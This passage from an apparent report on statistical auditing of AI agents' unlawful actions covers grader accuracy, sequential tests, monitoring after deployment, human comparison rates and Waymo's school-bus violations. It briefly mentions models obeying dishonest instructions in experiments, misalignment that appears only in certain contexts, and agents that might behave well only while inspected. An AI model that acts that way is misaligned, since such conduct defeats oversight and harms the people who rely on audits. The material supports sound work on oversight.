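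The formula works much less well when violations are rare and the auditor has to estimate the grader's accuracy. Suppose the grader flags 33 of the purchasing agent's 3,000 tasks, or 1.1%. The corrected rate is about 0.11% if the grader's specificity is 99%, but zero if it is 98.9% and 0.22% if it is 99.1%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 tasks that people had confirmed to be lawful, far more than the audit contains. Even if the auditor knew the specificity exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would leave a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

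In *prediction-powered inference*, a newer method that statisticians introduced in 2023, people check a random sample of the cases that a model has graded. The auditor then adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts to the rate that the model reported for all cases. This method does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it can save a lot of human work when failures are common. For the purchasing agent, however, checking 500 tasks would leave a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, nine times the threshold. If people found no violations in those 500 tasks, their verdicts alone would support a tighter bound of 0.6%.

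For rare violations, it is usually better to have people review every flag. If lawyers read the 33 flagged tasks and confirm three violations, the estimate is 3/(3,000 × 0.9), or about 0.11%, and the grader's false alarms no longer affect it. The auditor then needs to know only the grader's sensitivity, which planted violations can measure. If the grader catches 18 of 20 planted violations, the auditor should still allow for a true sensitivity as low as 72%.

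The joint exercise on fraud and leaks suggests that model graders of agents' conduct can be much less accurate than the one in these examples. Seah and colleagues compared two judge models with human reviewers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of runs and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the reviewers, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

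Some of these errors would matter in an audit of unlawful actions. The judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers failed an agent that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, because it had partly complied, but some judges passed it. In another case, a judge recognised that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal.

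To correct a count, an auditor needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because a disagreement rate combines missed violations and false alarms, which have different effects. About 65% of runs in the exercise failed. Suppose a judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% of runs. If all the disagreements were missed failures, its sensitivity would be about 77%, and an auditor would have to raise the bound from a clean audit by about 30%. If they were all false alarms, its specificity would be about 57%, and it would flag nearly 1,300 of the purchasing agent's 3,000 tasks even if every task were lawful.

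All of these corrections depend on the human verdicts being correct. In the joint exercise, human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the same conduct was harmful, and lawyers will sometimes disagree about whether an action was unlawful. An auditor can have two lawyers grade the same cases independently and report the violation rate under each one's verdicts.

### What Anthropic's evidence could rule out

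In August 2026, Anthropic published a wider assessment of whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

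METR published its opinion of that assessment in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. By Kaur's reasoning about odds, a rating of "low" is weak evidence that the risk is low if those methods would probably have produced the same rating when the risk was higher.

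METR's agreement also does not imply a low rate of unlawful actions. Models incapable of causing a catastrophe can still break into companies' computers, as they did in the seven runs Anthropic found.

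## Sampling and repeated testing after deployment

Once an agent is in use, an auditor can randomly sample its real actions and have people review them. The sample comes from the deployment distribution, so the auditor does not have to guess what situations the agent will face. But to keep the claim current, the auditor must test new results repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests do not account for this repetition.

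### Choosing which actions to review

The simplest design is a random sample from a complete log. Suppose the purchasing agent made 20,000 purchases last year, and the auditor wants to show that fewer than 20 (0.1%) were unlawful. If 20 were unlawful, a random sample of about 2,780 purchases would miss all of them 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size supports the claim. The sample can be slightly smaller than the usual 2,995 because it covers a noticeable share of all the purchases. The claim applies only to last year, and extending it to next year assumes that neither the agent nor its work will change.

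Auditors find more violations if they concentrate on suspicious cases, but they have to correct the estimated violation rate for oversampling those cases. Suppose an agent made a million purchases and a monitoring model flagged 10,000 of them. Lawyers review 2,000 flagged purchases and find ten violations, then review 2,000 unflagged ones and find none. Each flagged purchase they reviewed represents five flagged purchases, so the estimate is 50 violations in a million, or 0.005%. Without the correction, ten violations in 4,000 reviews would suggest a rate of 0.25%, which is 50 times the corrected estimate.

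This design is good at finding violations but poor at certifying their absence. Finding no violations in 2,000 unflagged purchases is still compatible with a violation rate of 0.15% among the 990,000 unflagged purchases, or nearly 1,500 undiscovered violations. To certify that the agent's violation rate is below 0.1%, the lawyers would have to review more of the unflagged purchases.

Incident reports cannot replace a sample. Suppose the company receives five credible reports of unlawful purchases out of a million purchases. If victims notice and report every violation, the rate is 0.0005%. If they report one in 200, it is 0.1%. The number of reports can also rise because more people are looking, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Reports can only give a lower bound on the rate. For example, three confirmed violations among 2,000 purchases mean that at least 0.15% of those purchases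 were unlawful.

### Why repeated checks inflate the error

Suppose the auditor reviews actions as they come in and passes the agent as soon as the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its violation rate falls below 0.1%. This repeats the earlier mistake of extending a test after a violation, with no limit on the number of extensions. An agent whose true violation rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first opportunity, but about a 12% chance of passing by the point at which an agent with four violations could pass. If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely, the agent will eventually pass.

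Researchers often make this mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a data stream whose distribution never changed and monitored it with an ordinary confidence bound set to a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked continuously.

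An auditor can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the planned checks. If the 5% is split equally among 12 monthly checks, certifying a rate below 0.1% requires 5,478 clean actions. A *sequential test*, which the auditor may check after every observation, requires far fewer.

### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test in the 1940s. It compares two possible violation rates, here the threshold of 0.1% and a good rate of 0.01%. After each reviewed action, the auditor updates a *likelihood ratio*, which starts at 1 and measures how much better the good rate explains the results so far than the threshold rate does.

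- A lawful action multiplies it by (1 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.001), or about 1.0009.
- A violation multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or one tenth.

The auditor certifies the agent when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. If no violations occur, the number of actions required is

ln(20) / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 3,327

Each violation divides the likelihood ratio by ten, which takes about 2,557 more lawful actions to offset. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.01% needs about 4,470 actions on average.

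Wald's original test also had a lower limit, at which the tester stopped and accepted the other hypothesis. In a later version, which Ramdas and colleagues credit to Darling and Robbins, the tester can continue as long as the evidence is insufficient. The auditor of the purchasing agent can therefore keep reviewing after a violation without planning to in advance.

#### Why the test is valid at every check

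The ratio works like the gambler's money in the betting test described earlier, which also starts at $1. If the agent's true rate is exactly 0.1%, the gambler's money changes on average by a factor of

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

The game is therefore fair, and if the true rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. No rule for when to stop can raise the expected amount above the initial $1. If the gambler had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, stopping there would break this rule. *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states the general result:

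P(the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The word "ever" is what allows the auditor to check after every action, and to stop or continue for any reason.

The proof holds even when actions are not independent, as Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. It requires only that each action reviewed from a bad agent has at least a 0.1% chance of being a violation, given everything reviewed before it. An agent that commits violations in bursts can break this condition if the auditor reads its actions in order. Drawing each action at random from a large log solves the problem because every draw has the same chance of finding a violation.

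#### Choosing the good rate

The auditor must choose the good rate before testing begins. The next table shows what different choices require for a threshold of 0.1%. The last column gives the rate below which an agent is certain to pass eventually if the auditor keeps testing.

| Good rate | Clean actions needed | Extra actions per violation | Certain to pass eventually below |
|---|---|---|---|
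| 0 | 2,995 | No number is enough | 0 |
| 0.001% | 3,025 | about 4,650 | 0.022% |
| 0.01% | 3,327 | about 2,557 | 0.039% |
| 0.05% | 5,987 | about 1,385 | 0.072% |

The first row is the zero-violation rule. In betting terms, the gambler stakes everything on every action being lawful, so a single violation leaves nothing to bet with. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. Choosing 0.01% instead requires only 332 more clean actions and allows the agent to recover from a violation.

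When the good rate is set to 0.01%, an agent at half the threshold has about a 51% chance of ever passing, compared with 22% under the zero-violation rule, but it could need a very long review.

### Confidence sequences and other bets

Many auditors would rather publish a current upper bound on the violation rate than a verdict. They can do this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds, one after each observation, that are all correct at once with a stated probability. To construct one, the auditor separately tests every possible violation rate and keeps those not yet ruled out.

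With a good rate of 0.01%, the upper bound after n clean actions is about 3/n plus 0.01 percentage points. After 10,000 actions, the bound is 0.04% if none was a violation and about 0.057% if one was. The ordinary bounds are 0.03% and 0.047%, but they hold only if the auditor fixed the number of actions in advance. The company could publish the confidence sequence and update it daily without raising the overall error rate above 5%.

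The same betting argument works without two fixed rates. A gambler can use earlier results to decide how much to stake, or divide the money among several possible good rates and add up the winnings. Each bet must be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis under test is true, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the next result. Statisticians call this running measure of evidence an *e-process*. These methods are useful when nobody knows what a good agent's violation rate should be, but they usually need more observations than a test with a well-chosen good rate.

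### Raising an alarm

The auditor reverses the bet to detect an agent whose violation rate has risen above the threshold, so the gambler now bets on a rate of 1% against 0.1%. Each violation multiplies the gambler's money by ten, and each lawful action reduces it by about 0.9%. Two violations among the first 179 reviewed actions bring the total to at least $20 and raise an alarm.

A long clean record makes this test slow to react. After 3,000 lawful actions the gambler has almost no money left and would need 14 violations in quick succession to reach $20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of them reaches its limit. Running so many tests makes a false alarm inevitable in the long run, so the auditor controls how often false alarms occur. If each test has an error rate of α, it takes at least 1/α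 observations on average to reach a false alarm.

With a limit of $20, that guarantees an average of only 20 actions between false alarms. To guarantee an average of at least a million, an auditor must raise the limit to $1 million. If the agent's violation rate then jumped to 1%, the alarm would sound after roughly 1,000 reviewed actions. Smaller increases take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes one such method, whose expected delay varies inversely with how much the change increases the model's average loss.

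### When the agent changes

If an agent's violation rate changes over time, a bound on its average rate may not hold for its current rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a method for data whose distribution keeps changing, but it bounds the average rate since monitoring began. If an agent commits no violations in 30,000 reviewed actions and its rate then rises to 0.2%, the average stays below 0.1% until reviewers have checked another 30,000 actions. An auditor who wants to know the current rate has to discard old results, which leaves fewer cases and a looser bound.

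After an update to the model, its instructions or its tools, the auditor should start again at $1. Carrying the gambler's money over from the old version would not produce a valid certificate for the new one, because a combined record that reached $20 would show only that the agent had not been at or above the threshold throughout. The new version could still be at or above it if the old one had been below. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) likewise limits exact guarantees for classifiers to a fixed decision rule and to measures that the auditor declared in advance.

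Frequent updates can therefore make certification impossible. If lawyers review 500 actions a week, they need almost seven weeks to review 3,327 clean actions, so a company that changes its agent every month would never finish.

### Election audits

Election officials already use sequential tests in *risk-limiting audits*, which check a reported result by examining randomly chosen paper ballots. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, so it corresponds to the false certification rate.

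*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) explains how to do this with confidence sequences. For a reported win by Alice over Bob, the auditor counts each vote for Alice as 1, each vote for Bob as 0 and each invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if the average over all ballots is above ½. The auditor draws ballots at random without replacement and stops when the lower confidence bound exceeds ½. If it never does, the auditor counts every ballot and learns the true result. Officials can switch to a full hand count at any time without increasing the risk.

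The number of ballots an audit must check depends mainly on the margin. With Wald's test and a 5% risk limit, confirming a 12-point lead between two candidates takes about 415 ballots on average, while confirming a one-point lead takes about 60,000.

In June 2026, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reported that an audit with a 5% risk limit had confirmed the outcomes of two primary elections. Officials hand-counted 706 batches of ballots, and their count agreed more than 99% with the machine count. The Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025) also reports that an audit confirmed its state's count. Texas began its first mandatory audit in November 2026. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, writes that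 16 states use risk-limiting audits and that some critics wanted a hand count of every ballot instead. Texas counties were still reviewing ballots when the article was written.

An agent's auditor rarely has such a reliable last resort. Reviewing a million purchases at five minutes each would take more than 80,000 hours, and lawyers might still disagree about whether some of them were lawful. An election audit also checks votes already cast, whereas a company wants to know what its agent will do next.

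### Monitoring models and agents

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to ignore harmless changes. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and tested it on distorted images, with an alarm set for a 10% increase in errors. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digits within the image consistently reduced the model's accuracy. In an experiment with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused a significant decline in accuracy. An alarm for any change in the images would have gone off much more often. Similarly, a company could let its agent's mix of suppliers change freely and raise an alarm only if violations became more common.

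*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses credit, census and insurance data to test whether models treat two groups alike. In its method, a hypothetical gambler bets that the groups' average scores differ. The researchers compared this with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch of data, which had a greatly inflated false-positive rate unless they corrected for the repeated testing. The corrected test was usually slower than betting to detect unfair models. Betting was still faster when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

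Sampling people unevenly by region and correcting with weights preserved the error guarantee, but detection took longer than with uniform sampling. The same would apply to an auditor who reviews mostly suspicious purchases, because large weights force the gambler to make smaller bets.

Researchers have recently applied similar methods to language models. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines whether a change in test results comes from the system or from the AI judge that grades it. The common method of repeatedly applying an ordinary test to recent results raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. An e-process and a carefully calibrated older method both kept false alarms to the intended rate, but the older method missed a subtle shift towards more lenient grading. An auditor who relies on an AI judge would particularly want to detect such a shift, because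 it makes an agent look more lawful than it is.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let auditors choose each test case based on earlier results. The method tests two claims separately. One is that the system performs well enough on every sufficiently common kind of case, and the other is that the auditor's search will eventually find a kind on which it does not. Rejecting the second claim means that the system passed this particular search. It shows that the system is reliable in general only if the search would have found any weakness that existed.

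The tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. That can be enough to show that an agent performs badly on some kind of task, but 20 cases without a violation could not certify a violation rate below 0.1%, because even the zero-violation formula gives an upper bound of about 14%.

### Logs, privacy and late discoveries

All these designs need a complete log. If an agent can send messages through a channel that the company does not record, no sample will include them. The company should not choose which records to sample, since it could leave out the worst ones. Auditors could copy two practices from elections. Texas officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to make the selection random. Georgia published a digital fingerprint of its vote tallies before its audit, so anyone could check that the tallies had not changed afterwards. A company could likewise publish a fingerprint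 of its log before the auditor draws the sample. This would expose later changes to the log, but not actions that were never logged.

Purchasing records may contain personal data and trade secrets. Sampling limits their exposure, because reviewing 3,327 of a million purchases reveals only 0.3% of them. Removing names protects people further, but it can hide what makes an action unlawful, such as the fact that a payee is an official's relative.

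Some violations are discovered only later. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with a bid until an investigation two years later reveals an agreement with a rival. Like any missed violations, these raise the upper bound that a clean sample supports. The auditor could wait before grading, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts late results. But after a six-month wait, the company may have replaced the agent that the results describe. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses substitute measures to use while waiting for results and recommends sequential methods as the basis for continuous checks, although its own evaluation uses simpler thresholds.

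A clean record cannot rule out that an agent behaves well only during inspections, so Singh argues that assurance after certification depends on continued observation or limits on what can happen next.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

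Article 72 does not mention sampling or set an error rate or schedule for checks, and it does not require anyone to estimate how often a system acts unlawfully. A provider that only waited for complaints would probably not be collecting data "actively", but the article leaves open whether providers must examine a random sample or may look only at suspicious cases. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, which gives providers further discretion.

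The original article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to adopt binding rules with a template for the monitoring plan by February 2, 2026. The amended article instead calls for guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027. That guidance could recommend random samples and tests that remain valid when results are checked repeatedly.

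Some agents will fall outside these duties altogether. The purchasing agent, for example, would probably not count as high-risk, so its provider would have no duty under Article 72 to monitor it. The article also does not cover sensitive operational data from law-enforcement authorities that use a system, although O'Keefe and colleagues consider the case for law-following AI strongest when agents exercise government power.

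## Human compliance rates and the level that counts as tolerable

The purchasing agent's threshold of 0.1% was only an example. A regulator would need a reason to choose it over 1% or 0.01%. Many people would base the threshold on human conduct and say that an agent should break the law no more often than the person whose job it does. Applying that standard requires measuring how often people break the law.

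### How often people break the law

Random tax audits provide some of the best figures on human compliance, because officials do not select the returns on suspicion. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used such audits, among other sources, to project that taxpayers paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. This figure is a share of the tax owed, and honest mistakes lower it, so it does not mean that 15% of taxpayers broke the law.

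The rate also depends heavily on opportunity. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1% of wage income, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income subject to little or no reporting by anyone else. Someone comparing an agent with human taxpayers would therefore have to use the same kinds of income as well as the same law.

Observers can count some traffic offences directly. On one day each year, US school bus drivers record the vehicles that illegally pass their stopped buses. State transport officials estimate from these counts that there are roughly 40 million illegal passes a year, or about one per bus every two school days. But the drivers don't count the vehicles that stop, so the survey does not show what share of motorists break the law.

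Surveys can record offences that nobody observed. About half of US drivers tell the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that they drove at least 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway in the past month. This is the share of drivers who did so at least once in a month, and the share of trips could be far lower. People may also forget offences or decline to admit them.

Official records usually miss even more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They studied former clients of the collapsed accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose books came under unusual scrutiny.

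Suppose a company has caught its human buyers breaking the law in 0.05% of purchases, and it catches one violation in three. The true human rate is then 0.15%. If lawyers review every record of the AI purchasing agent and find violations in 0.1%, the agent will look twice as bad as the buyers although it breaks the law less often.

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving people and agents the same task. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), participants told either another person or a language model how to report results in games where false reports earned more money, including one that imitated tax evasion. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. This result concerns obedience to a dishonest principal in a simple game, so it does not provide a human violation rate for purchasing or any other job.

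### The driving comparison

Driving offers much better data, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a test case, the zero-violation formula gives

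ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common, so the same claim about injuries would take only about 3.9 million miles without one.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, although the company was not directly responsible for either. Allowing two deaths raises the required distance to about 578 million miles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

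Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's two deaths in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the US average of about one in 80 million. But with only two deaths, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.15 to 4.6 times the average. The comparison also makes Waymo look worse than a matched one would, because the national figure divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, while Waymo's counts any fatal crash involving one of its cars and divides by Waymo's miles alone. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the national method gives one crash per 200 miles, while Waymo's method gives one crash per 100 miles for each car.

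For less severe outcomes, Waymo's figures show large differences:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The human injury rate includes an upward correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

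IIHS independently compared the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. It first had to judge which of 736 Waymo crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and chose 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is 90% lower. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so a regulator would have to specify which crashes count before setting a human standard.

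Empty cars also affect the comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of fairly severe crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes.

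Jang also had a language model classify crashes from the companies' written reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model correctly classified only seven of these. The reports' wording seems to have caused the errors. A grader of unlawful actions could make similar errors if it relied on the agent's own account.

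Other critics Zipper cites raise problems that more miles alone will not solve. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo has mostly driven on slower city streets. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this objection, because it excludes freeways and adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much remote human helpers contribute. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous.

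### Stopped school buses

In 2025, a software update caused a problem with how Waymo's cars responded to stopped school buses. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA cited a single media report but considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet drove about two million miles a week.

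Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designed the cars' software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on after wrongly calculating that it was in the way. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

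The citations did not cover every incident. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by November 24. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. By early January, the district knew of 20 incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (Campus Safety Magazine, 2026).

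The violations continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one on January 12. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car then prompted a remote assistant to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

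In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the fix was complete. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This suggests improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the offence.

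#### A good average and a repeated offence

These documents do not include the number of stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, so a violation rate per encounter cannot be calculated from them. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks in which it received the 12 citations, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. If the cars encountered one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, they encountered about 1,400, and the citations alone would mean a violation in about 0.9% of encounters.

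Waymo's crash statistics could not reveal this problem because none of the known violations caused a collision. The lack of collisions also doesn't show that passing the buses was safe. If 20 passes cause no collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a collision per pass is still about 14%.

An average over hundreds of millions of miles can also hide a fault that occurs only in a rare situation. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that concentrated risks and negligent driving matter to safety, as well as net failure rates. Likewise, the purchasing agent could break the law much less often than human buyers overall, yet enter a false value on every customs form for one unusual type of goods.

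Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on a recall for the same violation, and it still recalled the software. A comparison with human drivers would therefore not necessarily have excused Waymo's violations.

### Tolerances in financial auditing

When financial auditors test a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment, they choose a *tolerable rate of deviation*, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control. A common choice is 5%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, they need to check 59 payments and find no failures, the number given by the zero-violation formula.

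Auditors can accept a rate as high as 5% partly because they also check the accounts in other ways, and because a missing approval does not necessarily mean that a payment was wrong. The same threshold would be much more permissive for the purchasing agent, which could commit nearly 50,000 unlawful actions in a million purchases and still fall below it.

The European Court of Auditors comes closer to measuring unlawful actions. It samples EU payments to check whether they followed the rules, and treats an error rate above 2% of spending as material. It estimated rates of 5.6% for 2023 and 3.6% for 2024. Most errors are not fraud. Exceeding 2% affects the auditors' published opinion but does not stop the EU from spending, so the consequences are much milder than those of exceeding a deployment threshold would be.

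Auditors consider the nature of an error as well as its size. Under guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, even a small misstatement can be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. A $500 misstatement that hides a bribe could therefore be material even if a $500 arithmetic error would not be.

### Setting the limit before the test

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating the choice of a tolerable failure rate from the measurement of a system's actual rate. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs to which it applies, ε. Levy and Perl treat δ as a value judgement, like a speed limit, which developers should not make for themselves. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if this bound is no higher than δ.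 The developer must repeat the test after an important update.

The tool RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages these estimates over randomly chosen inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

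Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, which they borrow from aviation. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but do not give the number. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence takes more than two quintillion samples, so no developer could use the proposed calculation to show that a system meets this limit.

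The tools are also a poor fit for agents. An unlawful action may develop over hundreds of steps, with no single wrong answer whose confidence RoMA could record. When researchers applied RoMA to language models given inputs with small typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. The estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but an error that large would exceed the purchasing agent's threshold. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the specified range.

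The first stage does not depend on these tools. An authority could publish a threshold and a description of the audited distribution, and auditors could then use the Clopper–Pearson bound or a sequential test. This would prevent a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but the authority would still need a way to choose δ.

### Which rate to tolerate

#### The human rate

Matching human conduct is an appealing standard because replacing a person with an equally lawful agent should not increase the number of violations. To apply this standard, an auditor would sample work by people and by agents on the same kinds of task. The same lawyers should grade all of it without knowing whether a person or an agent did it.

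The human violation rate is also an estimate. Suppose lawyers find ten violations in 2,000 randomly chosen purchases by staff. The estimated rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.24% to 0.92%. Certifying that the agent's rate is below 0.5% takes 598 cases without a violation. Allowing for the uncertainty in the staff rate by certifying the agent below 0.24% takes about 1,250. Many companies could review either number of cases.

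Choosing which people to compare the agent with is harder. Waymo mainly compares its cars with all drivers in the same area, including drunk and distracted ones. Streetsblog USA objects to that standard in its headline *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). In purchasing, one dishonest buyer in 100 might commit every violation. An agent that matched the average violation rate would then break the law more often than 99% of the staff. A company that would fire the dishonest buyer has little reason to include their conduct in its standard.

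#### A stricter rate

Some people would hold agents to a stricter standard because copies of one model fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 human buyers has an independent 1% chance of adopting an illegal shortcut this year. About ten will adopt it, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If 1,000 copies of an agent share one model, there may be a 1% chance that all of them adopt it. The expected number is still ten, but 1,000 agents breaking the law in the same year could be a disaster.

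Lowering the threshold does not remove this risk. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August 2025 release, but those miles could not reveal a fault that the release introduced. Trying the release on 1% of the fleet might not have revealed the fault quickly either. On the earlier assumptions, those cars would meet about two stopped school buses a week and would take more than a year, on average, to commit their first violation. Testing each release with hundreds of staged or simulated school buses would be much faster.

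The scale at which an agent operates is a better argument for a stricter rate, and an audit can accommodate it. If a regulator will tolerate 100 violations a year from an agent that makes ten million purchases a year, the threshold is 0.001%, and an audit would need 299,572 clean cases to support it. If the agent's workload grew, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep the same limit of 100.

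Another argument is that courts cannot deter an agent with the threat of prison. They can still punish the company that runs it, and the company can correct every copy of the agent at once, as Waymo tried to do in less than two weeks. An audit can show whether violations fall after a correction, but not whether the company will keep looking for them.

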